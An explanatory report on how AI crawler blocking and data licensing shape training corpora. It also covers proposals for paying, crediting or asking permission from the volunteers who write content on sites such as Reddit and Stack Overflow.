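Reputable news sites block AI crawlers far more often than unreliable ones. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti report that 55.4% of the outlets that the rating site Media Bias/Fact Check scores high for factual reporting block OpenAI's training crawler, compared with 3.7% of those it scores low. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) reports a similar gap, with 60.0% of reputable news sites and 9.1% of misinformation sites disallowing at least one AI crawler.

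The training data shows some signs of this. In FineWeb, a large English corpus made from Common Crawl, the share of tokens from highly rated news outlets fell from 0.46% in the 2020 release to 0.26% in 2025, though other changes could have contributed. An automatic score of the corpus's educational quality rose slightly over a similar period, so reliable news became scarcer without the text as a whole getting worse.

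### What a model loses without the closed sites

Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, measured how losing the sites that block AI crawlers affects a model. They started from FineWeb-Edu, the part of FineWeb that a scoring model rated most educational, and removed every document from sites that blocked these crawlers as of January 2025, which was 8% of the tokens. They then trained two models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, one from the full corpus and one from the reduced corpus.

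The model trained on the reduced corpus did no worse than the one trained on the full corpus, averaging 42.8 on ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, compared with 42.5. The lead comes entirely from one test, Winogrande, where the scores were 57.5 and 52.2. On the other nine tests, the model trained on the full corpus averaged about 0.3 points higher. Differences this small in single training runs are best treated as noise.

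Removing another 1,158 news sites, which held about 4% of the remaining tokens, also made almost no difference. One reason is that other sites republish the news. Removing the closed sites only reduced the share of documents that had 50 words in a row in common with a New York Times article from 0.354% to 0.267%.

Medicine was the exception. The researchers took a model trained on 1.6 trillion tokens without the closed sites and gave it 100 billion more, with or without text from closed medical sites. The version with the medical text scored 63.0 on PubMedQA, a test based on biomedical research, compared with 61.4 for the version without it. On a test of public health and science claims, it scored 46.9, compared with 44.5. When they repeated the comparison on a model trained on only 100 billion tokens in total, the medical text did not help on PubMedQA and added just 0.6 points on the other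 test.

#### Do the results apply to the models of 2026?

Fan and colleagues leave open whether the gap grows with model size, but there are good reasons to think it might. A small model has little room for rare facts, so it may not learn much from a specialist source even when the source is in its training data. A larger model can learn more from the source, so it would lose more without it. When the researchers tested existing models on questions about New York Times articles, the score in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family rose from 24.4 at half a billion parameters to 36.4 at 7 billion. The medical results also suggest that the gap grows with size.

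The training runs were also tiny by current standards. Qwen3, which Alibaba released in 2025, was trained on 36 trillion tokens, 360 times as many as the models in the main comparison. A developer at that scale is closer to running out of good text, so losing 8% of it may matter more. Such a developer also has substitutes that the experiment didn't include, such as licensed text, synthetic text and live search.

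The experiment is weak evidence either way about Reddit. FineWeb-Edu favours text that resembles teaching material, so even the full version probably contained few arguments about tents, and none of the tests asked for that kind of advice. The result supports the narrower conclusion that a small general-purpose model can do without most of the sites that had closed by January 2025.

*Apertus* (2025) describes an open Swiss project that applied the same rule to much larger models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The builders removed text from sites that now block AI crawlers, even where Common Crawl had copied it before the block. English lost more tokens than the other languages. The builders did not train a second 70-billion-parameter model on data that included the removed text, so any loss in performance at that size is unknown.

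### Training only on openly licensed text

Some researchers go further and use only text whose owners have allowed anyone to reuse it. *The Common Pile v0.1* contains 8 terabytes of such text from 30 sources. Its builders trained two 7-billion-parameter models, both called Comma, on a filtered version. The table gives average scores on eleven tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming.

| Model | Training text | Tokens | Average score |
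|---|---|---:|---:|
| Comma | Openly licensed | 1 trillion | 54.7 |
| Llama 1 7B | Mostly unlicensed | 1 trillion | 53.4 |
| Comma | Openly licensed | 2 trillion | 57.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | Mostly unlicensed | 2 trillion | 55.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | Mostly unlicensed | 36 trillion | 71.3 |

On average, the open text matched its rivals from 2023, but Comma did well on programming and academic knowledge and badly on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible ending for an everyday situation. The 1-trillion-token version scored 62.6 on HellaSwag, and Llama scored 76.2. Comma's builders note that HellaSwag scores depend heavily on personal blogs, tutorials, and writing about hobbies and sports, which their corpus mostly lacks. Reddit has a great deal of writing on those subjects.

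Newer unlicensed corpora are harder to match than Llama's was. *Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025) trains identical models on different corpora. In its tests, the Comma data and another open collection, Common Corpus, trailed every carefully filtered corpus of mixed or unspecified licence at every size tested. A third permissively licensed corpus, MixtureVitae, averaged close to FineWeb-Edu at 1.7 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, but only because of two tests on which training on instruction-like text raises scores. On the other nine, FineWeb-Edu scored 0.64 and MixtureVitae 0.59. How the builders choose and mix the text evidently matters a lot, along with its licence.

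Open corpora rely on volunteer communities much more than most other corpora do. Stack Exchange supplied 13.5% of Comma's main training mixture, and Wikimedia's sites supplied 8.6%. If Stack Overflow's members stop writing, or the company stops releasing data dumps, open-corpus projects will have trouble finding a replacement they can legally republish.

Far less open text is available in languages other than English. *The German Commons* (2025) brings together 154 billion tokens, the largest collection of open German text. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (Van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues, 2026) gathers 36 billion tokens of Dutch, a thousandth of what Qwen3 trained on. It also includes about 207 billion tokens of English and 232 billion of computer code, so even a corpus that prioritizes Dutch is only about 7% Dutch.

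### Who can still get the data

Because of licences and crawler blocks, different developers train their models on different parts of the web. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that sites including the Wall Street Journal, the Washington Post, Bild and Le Monde allow OpenAI's crawlers but block other AI crawlers. The researchers attribute this to licensing agreements. Google and OpenAI also have access to Reddit's live feed, at a reported price that few academic groups could pay.

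Crawler blocks used to favour outsiders slightly, because site owners blocked the companies they had heard of. That advantage seems to be disappearing for those who depend on Common Crawl. In the 2024 audit, Common Crawl's crawler was blocked from about half as much text as OpenAI's. In AnswerIndex's November 2026 count, 17.8% of sites blocked Common Crawl and 16.8% blocked OpenAI. The audit measured tokens and AnswerIndex counted sites, so the change may be smaller than it looks, but many owners now clearly see Common Crawl's free archive as another way for AI companies to get their text.

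Longpre and colleagues point out that researchers in many fields use Common Crawl for work unrelated to AI products. When site owners restrict crawling to stop AI developers, these researchers lose access too, and they can't replace the archive by signing a contract with each site.

The main counterargument is that most community deals are not exclusive, so a cheaper licence for small buyers would be possible. Non-exclusive deals prevent one company from owning a community's writing, but they don't help a developer who can't afford the second or third licence. Some variety between developers may even be useful, since models trained on different sources are less likely to share the same gaps. Open projects benefit little from this because they mostly end up with a smaller set of text instead of a different one.

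Licensing income could also protect diversity by keeping communities open that would otherwise close. This is plausible for a struggling site such as Stack Overflow, but the company has not said how it spends the money. Reddit, which is funded mainly by advertising, would survive without the contracts. Small forums, which have no buyers for their content, are probably the communities most at risk of disappearing.

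## Paying, crediting and asking contributors

Reddit and Stack Overflow do not owe their contributors a share of the licensing fees. Platforms and developers can encourage good contributions in other ways, but these can only work if the benefit reaches contributors and rewards quality over quantity.

| Arrangement | Who benefits | What it rewards | Public evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
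| Contributor funds at image libraries | Photographers and artists | Volume, and at Adobe also sales | None known |
| Reddit's Contributor Program | Authors whose posts earn awards from readers | Popularity | None known |
| Royalties on estimated value | Individual contributors | Usefulness on a chosen test | Untested on volunteers |
| Payment to the community | Everyone who uses the site | Neither quality nor volume directly | Indirect |
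| Credit | Named authors, or only the site | Being cited | Good for awards, poor for links |
| Licensing signals | Mostly website owners | Use, or pages fetched | Too early to tell |

### Image libraries share some of their fees

The stock-photo company Shutterstock sells datasets to AI developers and pays contributors an average of 20% of what it receives. It divides the money in proportion to how much of each person's content is in a dataset, so two similar pictures of a lake earn twice as much as one. Since June 2023 it has also accepted pictures that it would reject for its ordinary marketplace, for use in datasets. That may suit buyers, since a developer of driverless cars needs dull photographs of road junctions, but it gives contributors a reason to upload in bulk.

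The payments are tiny. PetaPixel's *Shutterstock May Have Paid Out Over $4 Million* (2023) reports photographer Robert Kneschke's estimate that the median payment was $0.0069 per image, or $6.90 for a photographer with 1,000 images. Kneschke multiplied the median by Shutterstock's 615 million images to estimate a total of $4.24 million, but this figure is rough because the median doesn't reflect how large the biggest payments were.

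Adobe pays a yearly bonus to contributors whose work it considered for training Firefly, its family of image and video generators. The fourth bonus, in September 2026, depended on how many items Adobe had considered over the previous year and how many licences those items had sold. Adobe (2023) said the first bonus gave more weight to licences. Sales are a better sign of quality than the number of items, since somebody paid for the picture, but they show what customers want rather than what a model lacks. AI-generated pictures also count towards the bonus.

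Adobe sets payments at its own discretion and offers no opt-out, whereas Shutterstock has offered one since January 2023. Neither company appears to have reported whether paid contributors later contributed more or better work.

### What an equal share of Reddit's fees would be

Reddit's "other revenue" came to about $166 million in the four quarters to September 2026, including the $36 million it reported for the last quarter of 2025. PPC Land's *Reddit hits 726m revenue as AI powered ads drive 70 growth* describes "other revenue" as mainly data licensing. The table shows how much each user would get if Reddit shared all of this money, or 20% of it (Shutterstock's rate), using three different counts of Reddit's users.

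| Users counted | Number | Share of all the revenue | Share of 20% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Logged-in daily users (second quarter of 2026) | 52.6 million | $3.16 | $0.63 |
| All daily users (third quarter of 2026) | 130.3 million | $1.27 | $0.25 |
| Weekly users (second quarter of 2026) | Over 500 million | At most $0.33 | At most $0.07 |

These are upper limits, since not all of this revenue comes from licensing. If Reddit paid the earlier rough figure of four cents per comment, someone who commented ten times a week would earn about $21 a year, or about $4 at a fifth of that rate. People whose writing is in the archive would also have a claim to some of that money.

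Paying contributors per comment would be a bad idea even if the sums were larger. A chatbot can produce a comment for far less than a cent, so the scheme would pay spammers. Reddit could demand proof of identity before paying, but many people write about addiction or divorce there because they don't have to give the site their names.

### Reddit's payments for popular posts

Reddit pays some contributors through its Contributor Program, which turns "gold", an award readers buy for posts they like, into cash. According to Engadget's *Reddit turns top contributors' Reddit Gold into real-world money*, the programme was open at its launch in 2023 to adults in the United States with enough karma, who earned 90 cents or $1 per gold, depending on their karma. A contributor therefore earned nearly as much from one gold as each daily user would get if Reddit split a year's licensing revenue equally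 among them.

Reddit's programme pays contributors for popularity, so a good joke in a large forum can earn more than a correct answer about an obscure tax form. Kotaku's *Reddit might pay you for your best posts but not much* (2023) reports fears that it would encourage "karma farming", or posting whatever attracts votes. Reddit excluded some forums, which Kotaku thought could stop people from exploiting support groups for money but could also discourage useful comments in the excluded forums.

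### Royalties based on each person's value to the model

A developer could instead pay according to how much a contribution improves its model. The best-known rule for this is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation. Each contributor's share is the average of what they add on joining, taken over every order in which the contributors could join. *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) proposes dividing royalties among copyright owners in this way.

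Suppose Ana and Ben each explain the same database error equally well, and Chloe explains an old accounting program. A model earns $60 if it is trained on Ana's answer, Ben's answer or both. Chloe's answer adds $40 whatever else is in the corpus.

| Order of joining | Ana adds | Ben adds | Chloe adds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ana, Ben, Chloe | $60 | $0 | $40 |
| Ana, Chloe, Ben | $60 | $0 | $40 |
| Ben, Ana, Chloe | $0 | $60 | $40 |
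| Ben, Chloe, Ana | $0 | $60 | $40 |
| Chloe, Ana, Ben | $60 | $0 | $40 |
| Chloe, Ben, Ana | $0 | $60 | $40 |
| Average (Shapley value) | $30 | $30 | $40 |

In general, with n contributors, person i receives

φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over all n! orders, S is the set of people who joined before i, and v(S) is the value of a model trained on their work.

Chloe gets the most because nobody else covered her subject. Payment by volume would give each of them $33.33. A simpler method, which removes one person at a time and measures the loss, would give Ana and Ben nothing, because each one's answer makes the other's unnecessary.

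The Shapley value can still reward volume if people cheat. If Ana posts her answer again from a second account, three equivalent answers share the $60, so Ana gets $40 and Ben gets $20. The developer would have to remove duplicates before dividing the money, but a reworded copy is hard to recognise.

Computing the values is the larger problem. To do it exactly, the developer has to find v(S) for every possible group of contributors, training a separate model each time. Three people form 8 groups, counting the empty one. Twenty people form more than a million, and Reddit has tens of millions of contributors.

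*Data Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2019) reduces the work by sampling some of the orders at random, but it still requires a lot of retraining. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) avoids retraining by estimating each item's contribution while the model trains. The researchers tested it on language models much smaller than commercial ones.

A developer could also treat each platform as a single contributor. Ten platforms can be combined in only 1,024 ways, which is manageable with small models. This might help set a fair price for Reddit's data relative to Stack Overflow's, but it wouldn't divide Reddit's share among the people who wrote the posts.

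All these methods also depend on how the developer measures value. If the developer tests the model on mathematics, they assign no value to a helpful comment about a tent.

### Why a developer would buy too few answers

Gans extends his model of who answers questions by supposing that a developer pays a fixed amount for every accurate answer. He assumes that the developer can check accuracy perfectly, for example by running the suggested code, so the payment rewards quality. He concludes that the developer will still leave some worthwhile contributions unpaid.

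A simplified example shows why. Suppose each answer is worth $10 to the developer, and each extra dollar of pay attracts 10 more answers a week. At $4 the developer gets 40 answers and gains $6 on each, or $240. At $5 it gets 50 answers and gains $250. At $6 it gets 60 answers but gains only $240, because it must also pay an extra dollar for each of the 50 answers it could have had for $5. So it pays $5, and another 50 answers go unwritten even though people would have written them for between $5 and $10 each, less than they were worth to the developer.

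Gans's model adds a second reason. Higher pay makes it likelier that somebody else will answer soon, so each contributor has more reason to wait, and the pay buys fewer extra answers than the developer might expect. (His final formula contains an algebra slip. When corrected, it implies that a developer starts paying as soon as any answer is worth its price, but the developer still sets the rate too low.)

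The assumption that contributions can be checked is reasonable for code, which developers can run, but they can't verify a comment about grief or a camping trip that way.

### Small payments can put volunteers off

A small payment can produce worse results than no payment. In *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000), Gneezy and Rustichini gave students 50 questions from an intelligence test. Students who received only a fee for taking part answered about 28 correctly. Those also offered a tenth of a shekel (a few US cents) per correct answer got 23 right, and those offered a full shekel got about 35. In a second experiment, pupils collecting for charity raised less when they could keep 1% of the money than when they received nothing.

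The usual explanation is that payment changes how people see the task. Someone who helps a stranger for free can feel generous, but may feel underpaid if offered two cents.

Sun, Dong and McIntyre, in *Motivation of User-Generated Content* (2017), studied a case closer to Reddit's, a review site that introduced small payments for reviews. Total contributions fell. Members with few friends on the site wrote many more reviews, but those with many friends, whose loss would hurt a community most, wrote 90% fewer. The study was not a randomised experiment, so something else may have contributed to the fall.

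Payments don't always have this effect. *Economic Rewards to Motivate Blood Donations* (Lacetera, Macis and Slonim, 2013) reviews field studies of 19 incentives for giving blood, 18 of which increased donations. Most of the incentives were gifts such as vouchers or T-shirts, which people may see as thanks rather than wages. Adobe's yearly bonus is more like a gift than a payment per comment would be.

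The amounts in the Reddit table are well within the range where paying contributors carries a serious risk of discouraging them. But paying them nothing also does harm when a company visibly profits, and Stack Overflow's members complained bitterly about working for Google for free. Reddit could test payment on a random sample of forums before introducing it everywhere, and measure who stopped writing and how many posts it gained.

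### Returning money to the community

A platform can spend licensing revenue on things all contributors use instead of paying them individually. Stack Overflow told contributors that it invests this revenue in the platform and its tools, but gave no amounts, so outsiders can't tell whether the deals paid for anything the company wouldn't have bought anyway.

Gans notes that a site losing its traffic to chatbots may need money from AI developers to stay open. This argument applies better to Stack Overflow than to Reddit.

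Paying for moderation would be a good use of the money on Reddit, because moderation directly improves quality. Li, Hecht and Chancellor estimated in *Measuring the Monetary Value of Online Volunteer Work* (2022) that Reddit's moderators did work worth at least $3.4 million a year at market wages, about 2% of the $166 million. The estimate is based on logged actions, so it leaves out most of the time moderators spend reading and discussing.

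Paying volunteer moderators a wage could weaken their motives too, but better tools or a donation might not. In *Crowding Out in Blood Donation* (2008), Mellström and Johannesson asked 262 Swedish students whether they would become blood donors. Among women, 52% agreed without payment and 30% agreed when offered about $7. When they could give the money to charity instead, 53% agreed. Men's answers did not change significantly. The groups were small, but the result is a reason to let each forum choose a cause or a shared project to fund with its share of the fees.

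### Credit and links back

Recognition has better experimental support than small payments. Restivo and van de Rijt, in *Experimental Study of Informal Rewards in Peer Production* (2012), gave virtual medals called "barnstars" to randomly chosen editors from the most active 1% on Wikipedia. These editors then did 60% more work than similar editors who received none. In *Fostering Public Good Contributions with Symbolic Awards* (2017), Gallus gave awards to newcomers on German-language Wikipedia and found that about 20% more of them stayed active the following month.

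A link in a chatbot's answer is a much weaker form of recognition than a Wikipedia barnstar, because somebody whose old answer appears in ChatGPT probably never finds out, even when the citation is correct. Platforms could tell authors how often AI systems had displayed their work, but neither Reddit nor Stack Overflow appears to do this for ordinary contributors.

Links could also help a community by bringing in readers who later become contributors. CJR's *Reddit Is Winning the AI Game* (2025) reports that Reddit was the site that AI Overviews and Perplexity cited most between August 2024 and June 2025, and the second most cited by ChatGPT. Reddit's search visits still fell sharply a year later, though the citations may have made the fall smaller.

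### Asking permission with a standard signal

Most communities are too small to negotiate a contract, so several groups have developed standard terms that a crawler can read. Really Simple Licensing (RSL), which launched in September 2025, lets a website state what AI developers may do with its pages and what they must pay. Its backers included Reddit, Yahoo and the blogging site Medium. CJR found a month later that no major AI company had agreed to honour it.

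RSL's organisers also planned to collect fees for many sites at once, as music societies do for songwriters. That collective became the Internet Licensing Collective in November 2026 and announced its first customer, Yahoo, which uses the content in its AI search engine, Scout. *The Internet Licensing Collective Pays Publisher For AI Usage* (Schwartz, 2026) describes the collective as a non-profit led by publishers. *Yahoo Scout wird erster Kunde des Lizenzkollektivs ILC* (Seyfferth, 2026) reports that more than 3,000 media brands took part at the start.

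Yahoo pays a single fee that grows with its revenue, as Guaglione (2026) explains in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model*, but the amount is secret. According to a quotation in Deck (2026), *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model*, each publisher's share depends on how much of its content Scout uses and whether Scout credits it. A publisher might earn less when Scout uses its page only to check a fact. These rules reward usefulness better than a count of pages would, but they cover displaying content, not training on it. Yahoo had backed RSL from the start, so its signing is weak evidence that Google, OpenAI or Anthropic will sign too.

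Guaglione also reports that the consultancy Mather Economics estimates collective licensing could pay publishers 15% to 35% of AI companies' revenue. The estimate appeared on the day of Yahoo's announcement and comes from an economic model, so it is a poor guide to what developers will agree to pay.

Licensing fees may not reach the people who did the writing. Rijo (2026), in *AI licensing fees may bypass creators, University of Amsterdam paper argues*, reports the same concern in Europe, where fees go to rightsholders who are not necessarily the authors. The Amsterdam paper considers levies on AI and residual rights, which would let authors claim payment even after signing other rights away. Reddit's users receive none of the money even though they own the copyright to their posts.

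Pay-per-crawl charges a developer for each page its crawler fetches. The internet company Cloudflare began testing this in July 2025. *Reddit, AI, and the Era of Data Silos* (ykevinzhang, 2026) presents it as an alternative to a flat fee for unlimited use. Pay-per-crawl suits a forum too small to negotiate with Google, but a page of spam earns as much as a page of expert advice unless the owner sets different prices. A developer also pays only once for a page that it may use to train several models. Cloudflare does not appear to have published how much developers pay in total or named a leading AI developer that pays this way.

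Creative Commons proposed a set of preference signals in June 2025. Each includes a request for credit, and some also include a request that the developer support the people who maintain the data, support the wider community, or keep the resulting AI system open. The signals are requests rather than new licences, so they depend on developers' goodwill, and no leading developer appears to have committed to following them. But they suit volunteer communities better than a price list, because a site like Wikipedia can ask for help with its upkeep without putting a price on each article.

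These signals mostly let website owners state their terms. Human Consent Foundation's *Protect Human Creativity* describes a registry in which individuals can mark uses of their work as allowed, allowed with terms or prohibited. The registry is not a licensing organisation and collects no fees. A Reddit user could register a prohibition there, but Reddit would still hold the irrevocable licence the user had already granted.
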